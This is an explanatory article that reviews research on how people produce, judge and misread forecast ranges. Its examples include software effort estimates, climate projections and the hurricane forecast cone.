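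The nearest evidence comes from experiments by Bar-Hillel and Neter, described by Yaniv and Foster, in which people read a description of someone and predicted which category the person belonged to. People often chose a narrow category, such as the physics department, over a broader one that contained it, such as natural sciences. The broader answer was at least as likely to be correct, and in one experiment it had the higher expected payoff.

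Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found something similar when people could make their answers as broad or as narrow as they liked. People often gave answers that fell short of their own standard for confidence, especially when they knew little about the subject. A person needs some knowledge of a subject to give an answer that is both informative and likely to be correct. Without it, they have to give up one or the other. People could avoid this choice when they were allowed to answer "don't know." A forecaster who gives a narrow range on an unfamiliar subject may have had no acceptable way to say "I don't know."

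None of this excuses a professional who gives too narrow a range for the percentage stated. Guessing works at dinner because the host knows to allow some slack. A client who reads "90%" has been told how much slack to allow, and may build a factory based on it. A professional who wants to give a narrower, more informative range can state a lower percentage. For the baker, a range of 92 to 108 loaves is far too narrow as a 90% forecast, but it is calibrated as a 50% forecast.

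Leaving the percentage out is no better. The US Department of Agriculture publishes ranges for farm prices without saying how likely the price is to fall inside them, so a farmer can't tell whether they are meant as 50% ranges or 90% ranges. In research that Isengildina and Mattos review, the department's ranges for livestock prices one quarter ahead contained the actual price 48% of the time for chickens, 41% for cattle and 35% for hogs. Those rates would be reasonable for 50% ranges, at least for chickens, but far too low for 90% ranges.

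### How narrow is too narrow

People prefer forecasts to be slightly imprecise, however. In *The appeal of vague financial forecasts*, Du, Budescu and colleagues (2011) ran three experiments on how investors judge forecasts of company earnings. Slightly imprecise forecasts were the most popular, and ranges became less appealing as they got wider. Du and colleagues think investors first decide whether a single number or a range suits the subject, then look for the most precise range that seems reasonable. Companies seem to behave accordingly, since those with more uncertain earnings were more likely to give a range in 11 years of earnings forecasts.

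This is compatible with Yaniv and Foster's formula if people apply it before they know the outcome. An extremely narrow range will usually miss by many times its own width, which scores very badly under the formula, so a range of moderate width has the best expected score. Once the outcome is known, a single number that turned out to be exactly right looks best, and Isengildina and Mattos's students were willing to pay the most for one.

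People also seem to mind uncertainty less than many experts suppose. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that an unbiased appreciation of uncertainty "is not what people and organizations want". In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) suspected that people who hold this view confuse uncertain advice with hesitant advisers. In their 11 studies, 4,806 participants predicted uncertain events, mostly after reading an adviser's forecast, then rated the advice or chose between advisers.

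Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) reports that people rated hesitant advisers lower than confident ones, but rated uncertain advice at least as highly as certain advice. A hesitant adviser might say "I am not sure" before predicting that the Chicago Cubs would win. An adviser who gave uncertain advice without hesitating might say that the Cubs had a 57% chance of winning, or that two basketball teams would score between 197 and 217 points in total. When people had to choose between advisers, most preferred the one who gave uncertain advice. The one exception was that they disliked a confident adviser who added "probably".

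So an adviser can give a range without seeming unsure of it. But these studies mostly compared uncertain advice with certain advice, not wide ranges with narrow ones, so they don't show how people would react to a range as wide as a calibrated 90% forecast requires. The basketball range, 10 points either side of the predicted total, may have been quite narrow. A later paper, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice…* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023), used 12 points either side as a 75% range for one team's score. At that spread, if the two teams' scores vary independently, 10 points either side of their total would cover only about half of all games. People who are happy with that range might still object to a 90% range, which would be more than twice as wide.

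### Advisers who compete for clients

A preference for precision matters more when forecasters have to compete. Radzevick and Moore (2011) tested this in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, using experiments where some people sold advice to others. According to a New Scientist account quoted in *Do we prefer confidence or expertise* (2011), volunteers earned money by guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four advisers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weights the adviser thought likely.

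More confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and the advisers' answers became more precise as the game went on. When each buyer had only one adviser and decided whether to buy, the answers did not keep getting more precise. The advisers were still overconfident, and overconfidence still helped them sell, but competition made the overconfidence worse. One likely reason is that an adviser competing with three others has to seem better than them, not just worth the price, so if one narrows a forecast, the others lose customers unless they do the same.

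In the first round, buyers had no evidence of the advisers' accuracy and could compare only how sure each adviser claimed to be. Buyers did care about accuracy once they had some evidence of it, and in later rounds they tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before. The radio programme Marketplace's *It's not what you say…* (2009) left out this important finding when it told its audience that people overwhelmingly "choose confidence first".

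## When width is taken as a sign of competence

Buyers who have no record of an adviser's accuracy, as in the first round of that game, may treat certainty as a sign of ability. People can read a narrow range the same way. The baker may decide that the forecaster who said 95 to 105 sales knows more about selling bread than the one who said 60 to 140. A narrow range is often weak evidence of skill, though she could be right.

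### Two readings of a wide range

A wide range is more likely to contain the outcome, but it may also come from someone who knows less. *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain* (Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a forecast that tomorrow's temperature in Oslo will be between −35°C and +35°C. This is almost certain to be correct, but it doesn't help a visitor decide what to pack. A forecast of 15°C to 18°C is more likely to be wrong, yet it seems to come from someone who knows more about tomorrow's weather.

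Both readings are reasonable, because "certain" has two meanings. "It is certain" usually describes how likely something is to happen, and the wide range is more likely to contain the outcome. "I am certain" describes the speaker's state of mind, and the narrow range seems to express more confidence.

*Probabilities Associated with Precise and Vague Forecasts* (Løhre and Teigen, 2017) reports five experiments on which reading people adopt. In some, participants read forecasts that climate experts had made with high or low probability and filled in a matching range. In others, they saw the ranges and filled in the probabilities. Some participants matched wide ranges with high probabilities, which Løhre and Teigen call distributional thinking, but many matched them with low probabilities, which they call associative thinking.

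The associative answer is a mistake if both forecasts rest on the same knowledge. An expert who thinks there is a 60% chance of warming between 3°C and 4°C can't consistently think that warming between 2°C and 6°C is less likely. But if two experts have different knowledge, one could reasonably give a narrow range a high probability while the other gives a wide range a low one.

Distributional answers were somewhat more common when the same people saw both the wide and the narrow range, and associative answers were slightly more common when each person saw only one. This makes sense because anyone who sees 3–4°C beside 2–6°C can notice that one range lies inside the other. People usually see only one forecast, so they have nothing to compare it with.

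### Forecasts from two teams of climate scientists

Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues followed this up with six experiments on 1,028 people in Britain, Norway and the United States. In the first five, people read forecasts from two fictional teams of climate scientists. In experiments 1 and 2, one team expected the temperature to rise by 1.1°C to 6.4°C by 2099, and the other expected 2.2°C to 5.4°C. A second pair of forecasts covered sea level. None of the ranges had a percentage attached.

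The researchers varied the question that people answered about these forecasts. One version asked which forecast "conveys" more uncertainty, or more certainty. The other asked which was more likely, or more certain, to be correct. The experiments differed in other ways too:

| Experiment | Participants | Main feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 students in Britain | The same people answered both questions, on different days |
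| 2 | 201 online workers in the US | Different people answered each question |
| 3 | 238 online workers in the US | Both questions used the words "certain" or "uncertain" |
| 4 | 302 online workers in the US | People could not answer that the ranges were equal |
| 5 | 101 people recruited through a British university | A third team gave an even narrower range |
| 6 | 105 students in Norway | People rated the two ways of thinking about width |

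The third experiment dealt with a weakness in the first two. They had used "uncertainty" in one question and "likely" in the other, so people might have been reacting to those words rather than to the difference between conveying certainty and being correct.

The question about being correct has a right answer, because the narrow range lies entirely inside the wide one. Any temperature that makes the narrow forecast correct also makes the wide one correct, so the second team's range can't be more likely to contain the outcome, however good the team's science is.

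Even so, in the experiments with three answer options, only about 40% of people picked the wide range when asked about correctness. Another 25% picked the narrow one, and most of the rest thought the two were equal. People agreed much more about what the forecasts conveyed. Most thought the wide range conveyed more uncertainty and the narrow one more certainty.

Across both kinds of question in those experiments, 45% saw the narrow range as more certain and 26% saw the wide one that way. These figures depend partly on how often the researchers asked each kind of question, because asking what a range conveys invites people to think about the forecaster. The 40% figure is more informative, because that question pointed people towards the wide range and most still didn't choose it.

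Some of them may have understood that a wide range is more likely to be correct. In the fourth experiment, where "equal" was not an option, most people chose the wide range as more certain to be correct. In other research that Løhre and colleagues cite, most people also thought a wide range labeled 90% was more certain than a narrow one labeled 50%.

Whether people favour or distrust a precise estimate can depend on how the question is worded. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, describes an earlier study in which people found a precise estimate more believable than a vaguer one that contained it. But when others were asked which of the two they would be more sceptical about, they also chose the precise one.

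People's opinions of the two climate teams were more consistent. In the third experiment, they rated which team seemed more trustworthy, knowledgeable and competent, and which had better models, on a scale from 1 (the team with the wide range) to 5 (the team with the narrow range). The average was 3.50 among people who had considered what the ranges conveyed and 3.29 among those who had considered which was correct. Both groups favoured the team with the narrow range, though thinking about correctness slightly weakened this preference.

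In the fourth experiment, people rated the expertise of each team separately. Løhre and colleagues report in their supplement that the team with the narrow temperature range averaged 3.79 and the team with the wide one 2.82, while the averages for sea level were 3.70 and 2.80. These are large differences, given that people knew nothing about either team except its forecasts. People also found the narrow forecasts slightly easier to understand, by about a quarter of a point.

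The fifth experiment found no clear link between people's numeracy and their choices. But only 31 to 35 people answered each version of the question, so the experiment could easily have missed a link, such as a preference for the wide range among people who are good with numbers.

In the sixth experiment, students were given explanations of two views, that width means uncertainty and that wide ranges are more certain to be correct. They then rated how intuitive, natural, appealing, logical and complicated each view seemed. On a seven-point scale, they rated the first view an average of 0.42 points more favourably. Neither numeracy nor scores on a test of whether people stop to question a tempting wrong answer predicted which view they favoured. Students who scored higher on the test tended to rate both views more favourably, which is sensible because both are true.

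But Teigen reports that in the 2017 experiments, it was less numerate people who thought narrow ranges and high probabilities go together. So numeracy may help people work out which range is more probable without changing which way of thinking feels natural.

### From a narrow range to a skilled forecaster

The reasoning behind these ratings seems to be:

1. People who know more about a subject can give narrower ranges.
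2. This forecaster has given a narrow range.
3. So this forecaster probably knows more.

People who know a lot about a subject can give narrow ranges, but people who know little can give them too. A narrow range is a sign of competence only if people who know a lot give one more often than people who know little.

If forecasters are well calibrated, the one who gives narrower ranges is generally more accurate. Suppose two forecasters give the baker 90% ranges every Saturday, and both forecasters' ranges contain the actual number 90% of the time. If one's ranges are 40 loaves wide and the other's are 20, the second forecaster's errors must generally be smaller, or the narrower ranges would miss more often. *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates* (Jørgensen, 2019) describes this standard in its full title as "maximizing informativeness subject to calibration".

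The forecasters must also be answering the same question with the same stated coverage. Otherwise, one range may be narrower only because it is for a nearer date, or because it is a 50% range and the other is a 90% range.

Even when two forecasters are both calibrated over a year, the width of a single range can mislead people about who is more skilled. Suppose a baker asks both how many loaves will sell next Saturday, when a street festival might take place, and only one of them has heard about it. That forecaster might say 80 to 200, while the other gives the usual 80 to 120. This week, the wider range comes from the forecaster who knows more. To judge skill from width, the baker needs to compare their ranges over many Saturdays.

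She usually has much less to go on. Suppose 80% of skilled forecasters and 60% of unskilled ones give narrow ranges, and she thinks a new forecaster is equally likely to be either. Out of 100 skilled and 100 unskilled forecasters, 80 skilled and 60 unskilled ones would give a narrow range. The chance that someone who gives one is skilled is therefore

**80 / (80 + 60) = 57%**

That is barely higher than the 50% she started with. She would learn more from a wide range. Only 20 skilled forecasters and 40 unskilled ones would give one, so the chance of skill would fall to 33%. A narrow range would raise the chance from 50% to 80% only if skilled forecasters gave narrow ranges four times as often as unskilled ones.

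A second narrow range from the same person may add little evidence of skill. If each range were independent evidence, two narrow ones would raise the chance of skill to 64%. But if some people habitually give narrow ranges, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at 57%.

These percentages are invented, and the real ones will vary by field. Experts sometimes give narrower ranges than novices, but with no better hit rates. In a field where overconfidence is more common among the unskilled, a narrow range could even suggest a lack of skill.

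### How software developers judge each other

Software companies often ask developers for the least and most time a job could take. *Better Sure than Safe?* (Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, 2004) quotes a developer who said that giving very wide ranges "will be interpreted as a total lack of competence".

The researchers tested whether that fear was justified. They showed 37 software professionals the records of two imaginary developers who had each estimated the same five tasks. Both had given the same best guesses, taken the same time and claimed to be 90% sure of their ranges. The only difference was that one had given much wider ranges, which contained the actual time on four of the five tasks, compared with three for the other.

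When asked to choose as a project manager would, 35 of the 37 participants preferred the developer with the narrow ranges. Twenty-nine thought that developer knew more about how to do the tasks, while only one thought the other did. The two developers' best guesses were identical, so nothing else in the records supported this judgment.

The wide ranges had the better average interval score, 15.8 compared with 23.7 for the narrow ones (lower is better). Five tasks are too few to prove much about either developer, but these results favoured the one almost everybody rejected.

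In a second comparison, both developers gave the same ranges, which were right three times out of five, but one claimed to be 90% sure and the other 60%. This time, 15 people preferred the developer who claimed 90% and 14 the one who claimed 60%. A low percentage therefore seems to hurt a developer's reputation less than a wide range does. Someone who fears looking incompetent might do better to give a narrow range with an honest percentage than a wide range labeled 90%.

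Jørgensen, in *The Use of Precision of Software Development Effort Estimates to Communicate Uncertainty* (2016), put a similar choice to 236 developers and project managers in Poland, Romania and Ukraine. Four imaginary developers had estimated the same project, and participants chose the most and least competent:

| Estimate in work-hours | Chosen as most competent | Chosen as least competent |
|---|---|---|
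| 1,020 | 6% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 13% |
| 900 to 1,100 | 74% | 1% |
| 500 to 1,500 | 9% | 55% |

Precision doesn't always impress people. Far more of them judged the developer who said 1,020 to be the least competent than the most competent. In a follow-up with 83 developers, very narrow ranges also made a poor impression.

Half of the original participants then learned that the project had taken 800 hours, and the other half that it had taken 1,200. Both figures fall outside the range of 900 to 1,100, yet 69% of the first group and 55% of the second called that range the most accurate estimate. In each group, 52% chose 500 to 1,500 as the least accurate, although it was the only range that contained the actual number of hours.

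As Jørgensen acknowledges, people had to pick a single winner, so a slight preference shared by many of them could have produced a large majority. They also knew nothing else about the developers, and none of the estimates came with a confidence percentage.

But real projects suggest that their preferences could serve them badly. The popular range allowed for an error of 10% either way. In earlier research Jørgensen describes, most developers thought their estimates had at least a 60% chance of being that close to the actual time, but only 15% were. In another study he cites, 12.8% of 3,650 software projects took more than twice as long as estimated. If the imaginary project were like those, even the range of 500 to 1,500 hours would be too narrow for 90% coverage.

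Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken provide some direct evidence on whether narrow ranges come from better estimators. Across 49 activities in three real software projects, they found no significant link between the width of a range and the accuracy of the best guess. Each project had fewer than 20 activities, so they could have missed a modest link.

They also asked 20 professionals to estimate a project that had taken about 2,400 hours. All 20 best guesses were too low, and only two of the 90% ranges contained the actual time. Both came from the five managers who dealt with contracts and customers. The five project managers had more technical knowledge and gave ranges less than half as wide relative to their estimates, but none of those ranges contained the actual time.

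The researchers suggest that technical staff break a project into activities and add up the hours, which leaves out unforeseen work. If so, a narrow range would be a sign of technical knowledge but not of a good forecast. One project is weak evidence for that explanation, though.

*Characteristics of Software Engineers with Optimistic Predictions* (Jørgensen, Faugli and Gruschke, 2007) reports a study in which 20 developers estimated and then completed five programming tasks. Developers who were more confident in their estimates tended to be more over-optimistic about how quickly they would finish, as did less skilled developers. The results are tentative because the sample was small, but they don't support choosing developers based on how certain they seem.

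### When the world is unpredictable

A range may be wide because the forecaster knows little, or because the outcome could vary a lot. Teigen contrasts the distance to a holiday destination, which is fixed, with the price of a flight there, which varies. A wide range for the distance suggests ignorance, but someone who gives a wide range for the price may know the market well.

The baker's sales show how much this matters. Suppose one forecaster has records for 4 Saturdays and another has records for 100. Both find average sales of 100 loaves, and both know that sales vary with a standard deviation of 12. Their calibrated 90% ranges would be:

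| Saturdays on record | Range for the long-run average | Range for next Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90 to 110 | 78 to 122 |
| 100 | 98 to 102 | 80 to 120 |

The better-informed forecaster's range for the long-run average is a fifth as wide as the other forecaster's, but the range for next Saturday is only about 10% narrower because neither forecaster can remove the ordinary variation in sales.

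Overconfidence can easily hide such a small difference. If the forecaster with four Saturdays on record gave a range 40% as wide as it should be, the range would run from 91 to 109, and that forecaster would seem to know far more than the one with 100 Saturdays.

Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues tried to make people think about variation in the world by telling some of them that the climate forecasts covered "different countries" or "different parts of the world". This didn't significantly change which range they chose. But it may not have been a fair test of whether people understand that variation can make a range wider. Both teams were forecasting the same planet, so variation between countries couldn't explain why one team's range was wider.

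When two people forecast the same thing, any difference in the width of their ranges must come from the forecasters, but the one with the wider range may know about a risk that the other has missed. Some of the 37 software professionals seemed to recognise this. Almost none of them thought the developer with the wide ranges knew more about the tasks, but 17 thought that developer knew more about the uncertainty, compared with 11 who thought the other developer did.

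The same problem arises when a forecaster changes a range. *Trusting an uncertain forecaster* (Løhre, Teigen and Hohle, 2015) described a fictional climate scientist who made one forecast in 2001 and another in 2014. People trusted the scientist more if the range had become narrower, and they thought better of the same 2014 range when it followed a wider one. More knowledge often makes ranges narrower, but a scientist who discovers a new way for ice sheets to melt may need to widen the range.

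People seem to allow for this in some cases. In a second experiment, widening the range reduced trust when the scientist lowered the bottom limit, but not when they raised the top one. The researchers had expected this because people may take a higher top limit as a warning of greater danger rather than an admission of doubt.

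## Misreading the limits and what lies between them

People can misread a range whatever they think of the forecaster. Suppose the baker receives a 90% range of 80 to 120 loaves for next Saturday. She might think that sales of 125 would prove the forecast wrong, or that sales of 82 are as likely as sales of 100. If she owns two shops, she might think that one will sell 80 loaves and the other 120. Or she might be given a range for her average Saturday sales and read it as a forecast for next Saturday. Some of these mistakes come from not knowing what a range means, but others, which even experts make, come mainly from how the range is displayed.

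### Limits read as walls

The limits of a 90% range are only cut-offs that the forecaster chose. On the baker's bell-shaped forecast, sales of 121 are only a little less likely than sales of 120, and about one Saturday in ten should fall outside the range. People who treat the limits as hard boundaries think that any outcome inside them makes the forecast right and any outcome outside makes it wrong.

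Teigen, Løhre and Hohle (2018), in *The boundary effect*, told people what had happened after a forecast and asked how correct it had been, from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct). In one experiment, 248 Americans read about two geologists. One gave a 50% chance that a flood would extend 4 to 7 km from a river, and the other gave a 90% chance that it would extend 2 to 9 km. Four groups then learned of different outcomes, and gave these average ratings:

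| How far the flood extended | Rating of the 50% range (4 to 7 km) | Rating of the 90% range (2 to 9 km) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 2.58 | 6.06 |
| 3 km | 3.46 | 6.03 |
| 8 km | 3.85 | 5.92 |
| 9 km | 2.79 | 6.21 |

The two geologists had made practically the same forecast. Both ranges fit a bell curve centred on 5.5 km with a standard deviation of 2.2 km, which has about half its probability between 4 and 7 km and about 90% between 2 and 9 km. Yet people thought one geologist was mostly right and the other mostly wrong, even though a 50% range should miss half the time.

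Although people still treated the limits as firm boundaries, the percentages did affect what they thought before they knew the outcome. About 87% said that the geologist with the wide 90% range conveyed more certainty, and 58% thought that this geologist used the more advanced models. In an earlier experiment about a volcano, where neither range had a percentage, 88% said that the narrow range conveyed more certainty, and 87% thought that its author used the better models. The stories differed too, but the reversal suggests that a stated percentage can stop people from taking a narrow range as a sign of skill.

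People hardly cared where the outcome fell within the limits. Teigen and colleagues told 180 Norwegian students that one hydrologist had forecast that a lake would rise 40 cm and another that it would rise 20 to 60 cm. The further the actual rise was from 40 cm, the lower the students rated the single-number forecast. They rated the range about equally correct for rises of 40, 50 and 60 cm, and much less correct for 70 cm. Their ratings of the second hydrologist's expertise and trustworthiness followed the same pattern.

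These participants judged how correct each forecast was, whereas people answering the United Nations question said which estimate was better. That difference may explain why the results seem to conflict. About 90% of people in the United Nations study preferred a narrow range that missed the true value, but they could have thought it was wrong and still found it more useful.

Calling a miss incorrect isn't obviously a mistake. Teigen and colleagues say that their question has no right answer, and researchers also sort outcomes into hits and misses when they measure observed coverage. It is a mistake to lose faith in a forecaster because of one miss, or to prepare only for outcomes inside the range. The experiments provide some evidence of the first mistake, since people trusted the hydrologist less after a single miss. They don't test the second, because people gave their ratings after the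 event.

Poor numeracy doesn't seem to be the cause. In a further experiment, the more numerate students distinguished even more sharply between a range that contained the outcome and one that didn't. Stating the coverage again made no significant difference. A range written as two numbers with a dash between them looks like a boundary, and even people who understand percentages judge the forecast by whether the outcome falls inside it.

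People are more forgiving of a forecast that turns out too low if it says the highest value "can" happen than if it gives that value as the end of a range. Teigen and colleagues told 195 students that experts expected the lake to rise by 20 to 60 cm, and asked them to complete an expert's statement that the water "can rise by" some amount. Most (79%) wrote 60 cm. When the lake then rose by 70 cm, those students still thought the statement fairly accurate. But "can" doesn't give a probability, so a homeowner who hears that the water can rise by 60 cm doesn't know whether the chance of a higher flood is one in ten or one in a thousand.

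### A range mistaken for a high and a low

Suppose the forecast for tomorrow's high is 60°F, with an 80% range of 55°F to 65°F. Some readers will conclude that the temperature will climb to 65°F in the afternoon and drop to 55°F at night. They read the uncertainty about the high as a firm forecast of both the high and the low. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (Joslyn and Savelli, 2021) calls this a deterministic construal error, which means mistaking a display of uncertainty for one of some definite quantity.

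*The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013) reports a misreading that the researchers discovered by accident. Participants saw forecasts for the daytime high and night-time low, each with a bracket marking its 80% range. The most likely temperature was in the middle of the bracket, and a prominent key explained all the numbers. But when asked for the most likely high and low, 36% of participants misread the upper limit as the daytime high and the lower limit as the night-time low. The misreading also led to worse decisions about when to issue heat and freeze warnings.

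The researchers then tried to fix the graphic, but none of their changes helped. They replaced solid lines with broken ones, blurred the ends of the range, turned the bracket round and moved the key inside the forecast. They also drew a separate line joining the real daytime high to the real night-time low to show the daily change. People made the same mistake when the forecast gave a single temperature with a plus-or-minus figure, even though they had to add or subtract to reach the wrong answer.

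Removing the graphic worked. When the same information appeared as text, 94% of people correctly identified the forecast high and low, and their decisions were as good as those of people who had the graphics.

The success of plain text suggests that most of these people could understand a range, and that the picture caused their mistake. Weather websites often show the day's high and low together, so people probably thought they recognised the bracket and didn't need the key. In a later study that Joslyn and Savelli describe, an experimenter read the key aloud before people began, and they made the mistake just as often. Using the forecast helped more than hearing it explained, since people made fewer errors after their first attempt.

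Professionals make similar mistakes with other displays. Joslyn and Savelli cite a study in which weather forecasters looked at a map where stronger colours meant a higher chance of rain. A third of them thought stronger colours meant more rain. They knew what a probability was, but they were used to maps that show amounts.

Text doesn't always prevent the error, though. When researchers asked Germans about a 30% chance of rain, most thought it would rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the time. In another study, people made these mistakes less often when the forecast also gave the chance of no rain. A chance of no rain is hard to reconcile with either misreading.

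The error may be more common outside the laboratory than these studies suggest. Joslyn and Savelli point out that in most experiments on graphics, researchers tell participants at the start that the graphics will show uncertainty. Someone who comes across the same graphic on a website gets no such warning.

### What lies between the limits

A range and its percentage don't show which values inside the range are most likely. The baker's bell-shaped forecast gives about a 60% chance of selling between 90 and 110 loaves and only a 6% chance of selling between 80 and 85. If she spread the 90% evenly across the range, she would put those chances at 45% and 11%, and would worry too much about very quiet Saturdays.

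The higher the stated coverage, the more this matters. For a bell-shaped forecast, these are the chances of an outcome in the middle half of the range:

| Stated coverage | True chance | Chance if all values inside are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26% | 25% |
| 90% | 59% | 45% |
| 95% | 67% | 48% |

A reader who treats all the values in a range as equally likely will be nearly right for a 50% range, but will badly underestimate the chance of values near the middle of a 95% range.

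Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, tested what shape of distribution people infer from a range. They gave participants ranges for the annual rainfall of fictitious towns, then asked how likely future totals were to fall within various distances of the average, which showed roughly how each person had spread the probability. Participants more often imagined a flat distribution, or a bell curve that was too spread out, when ranges had high coverage than when they had moderate coverage, such as 75%. High coverage therefore seems to make people more likely to misjudge the shape, and it also makes a flat reading more harmful.

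It is less clear who makes this mistake. In that study, highly numerate participants gave more accurate estimates overall but were also more likely to imagine a flat distribution. Joslyn and Savelli describe another experiment in which most people imagined something close to a bell curve, and less numerate people imagined a flatter one. A 2015 study by Dieckmann and colleagues, cited by Teigen and colleagues, found only that some people think all values in a range are equally likely.

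Readers misread prediction intervals partly because they have to guess what the charts mean. Karagappa, Kaur Betz and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Communication in Time Series Predictions*, asked 31 people, including staff from local health authorities, to estimate probabilities from forecast charts. The charts marked less likely values with fading colour, overlapping bands or smaller circles. In about a third of the tasks, people still said they didn't have the information they needed. Some wanted to know how the bands related to probabilities, and others about the forecasting model.

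When people have to guess the shape of the distribution, they may also guess what they would like to be true. Given a range of 80 to 120, a baker who hopes to pay off a loan could expect about 115, while one who wants a quiet weekend could expect 85, even though both accept the range. Dieckmann and colleagues argued in 2017 that imprecise ranges make this kind of motivated reasoning easier.

The lake experiment contains a possible example. Before the students learned how far the water had risen, they had to say what rise an expert who expected 20 to 60 cm would consider most likely. Half wrote 40 cm, the middle of the range, but the average was 34.5 cm because the others mostly chose lower numbers. They may have been hoping for a smaller flood, or they may have reasoned, sensibly, that small floods are more common than large ones. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could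 show the same range to people with opposite hopes, such as a farmer who needs rain and a neighbour planning an outdoor wedding.

Readers make this error partly because they lack knowledge, since someone who has never seen a bell curve can't be expected to imagine one. But even a statistician can't work out the shape of a distribution from two limits and a percentage, so if forecasters don't describe the shape, readers are likely to assume one.

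### An average mistaken for a single outcome

If the baker read the confidence interval for her average Saturday sales as a forecast for next Saturday, she would be far too sure of that day's sales. People can make the same mistake when choosing between two options, taking a small but precisely measured difference between two averages to mean that one option will always beat the other.

In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) measured how much people would overpay as a result. Participants imagined competing against an equally skilled opponent to slide a boulder farther across ice. The winner would get 250 "Ice Dollars", and the participant could rent a special boulder that tended to slide farther.

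The special boulder slid 104 metres on average and the standard one 100 metres. But individual slides with either boulder had a standard deviation of about 15 metres, so the special boulder would beat the standard one only 57% of the time. Renting it raised the chance of winning the prize from 50% to 57%. To someone who cared only about average winnings, that was worth 7% of the 250 Ice Dollar prize, or 17.5 Ice Dollars.

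Some participants saw a chart with 95% confidence intervals for the two averages, calculated from 1,000 slides with each boulder. These reached about 1 metre either side of each average and didn't overlap. Others saw 95% prediction intervals for individual slides, which reached about 30 metres either side and overlapped almost completely. The captions correctly explained whichever intervals people saw. The average answers were:

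| | Saw confidence intervals | Saw prediction intervals | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning with the special boulder | 86% | 67% | 57% |
| Most they would pay, in Ice Dollars | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |

People who saw the confidence intervals were willing to pay 60% more than the other group for the same boulder. Both groups offered too much, perhaps partly because the slider started at 250. But it started there for everyone, so it doesn't explain the difference between the groups.

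Longer captions helped somewhat. When the text gave both kinds of interval, people who saw confidence intervals in the chart would pay 72 Ice Dollars and people who saw prediction intervals would pay 54. The gap had shrunk from 30 to 18, but the chart still influenced people who had both intervals in the text.

In a second experiment, Hofman and colleagues asked people to show where they thought 100 slides with each boulder would land. All the groups got the averages about right. But people who had seen confidence intervals greatly underestimated how much the slides varied, giving an average standard deviation of about 11 metres when the true figure was 15.3. Those who had seen prediction intervals overestimated it but came closer, at about 17.5 metres.

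Confidence intervals also made it harder to tell a small advantage from a large one. For some participants, the special boulder's average was 116 metres, which gave it a 76% chance of winning, 19 percentage points higher than the 57% in the original version. Among people who saw confidence intervals, the average estimate was only 3 points higher for the better boulder, partly because many estimates for the weaker one were already close to 100%. Among those who saw prediction intervals, the average estimate was 10 points higher, and estimates for the better boulder were about right.

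Training doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues report three further experiments and conclude that even experts confuse the precision of an average with the predictability of individual outcomes. To estimate the spread of single slides from the confidence intervals in the boulder chart, a reader would have to multiply their width by the square root of 1,000, or about 32. Few people would think to do that, and nobody could do it reliably by eye. The chart encourages the error because it shows how precisely the average is known, while the decision depends on how much single slides vary.

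### The hurricane cone

Several of these misreadings occur together when Americans look at a hurricane forecast. The US National Hurricane Center publishes a map with a cone that starts at the storm and widens along its expected path. Many people call it the "cone of uncertainty", and it is probably the most familiar prediction interval in the country.

The hurricane forecast cone has a lower stated coverage than many people would guess. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, forecasters draw a circle around the storm's expected position at each of eight times, up to five days ahead. They make each circle just large enough to hold two-thirds of the errors from the previous five years' forecasts, then join the circles to form the cone. For Atlantic storms in 2026, the radius grows from 25 nautical miles at 12 hours to 95 at three days and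 200 at five days. At any one of those times, the storm's centre has about a one-in-three chance of being outside the circle.

The cone shows only the probable path of the storm's centre. Damaging winds and rain can reach far beyond it, even if the centre follows the expected path exactly. The circles that form the cone are the same size for every Atlantic storm in a season, so a wide cone doesn't mean that a storm is large or unusually hard to forecast. The National Hurricane Center made the 2026 Atlantic cone 4–8% smaller than the 2025 one because of its recent forecasting record, not because it expected smaller storms.

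Evans, Broad and colleagues (2022), in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the “Cone of Uncertainty”*, showed the map to 2,847 people in Florida and asked true-or-false questions about it. Many got these wrong:

| Mistaken belief | Share who held it | Type of misreading |
|---|---|---|
| The cone shows all possible paths of the storm's centre | 48% | Limits read as walls |
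| The cone shows that areas outside it are not predicted to be damaged | 48% | Limits read as walls |
| The map shows the forecast size of the storm | 44% | Uncertainty read as a definite quantity |
| The map shows where damage will occur | 40% | Uncertainty read as a definite quantity |

These figures don't separate people who held a mistaken belief from people who had no idea, because someone who guesses at a true-or-false question is wrong half the time. Some respondents may also have been inattentive. When asked about the letters that mark a storm's strength, 29% said they would be most worried by a tropical depression, the weakest kind, and only 26% by a major hurricane.

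Other evidence shows that the misreadings are real, though the survey doesn't establish how common they are. According to the University of Miami's *That uncanny cone* (2022), some people in focus groups thought they would be safer just outside the cone, and others thought there was no risk beyond it. Joslyn and Savelli also describe an experiment in which people who saw the cone expected the hurricane to do more damage over time, while people who saw only a single path did not. Guessing can't explain that difference. The cone widens because the forecast gets less certain, but people seem to have concluded that the storm was growing.

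People can't work out the two-thirds figure from the cone's outline, so some of the confusion comes from missing information that forecasters could supply. In one experiment, people were less likely to take the cone for the size of the storm after reading that its width "tells you nothing about the size or intensity of the storm". But the shape itself also misleads people, and this has been hard to fix. The University of Miami researchers tested two versions with different colours and other changes, and most people still had trouble reading them. In *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida*, Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007) had already blamed features of the graphic for confusion during the 2004 season and urged forecasters to test their graphics more rigorously.

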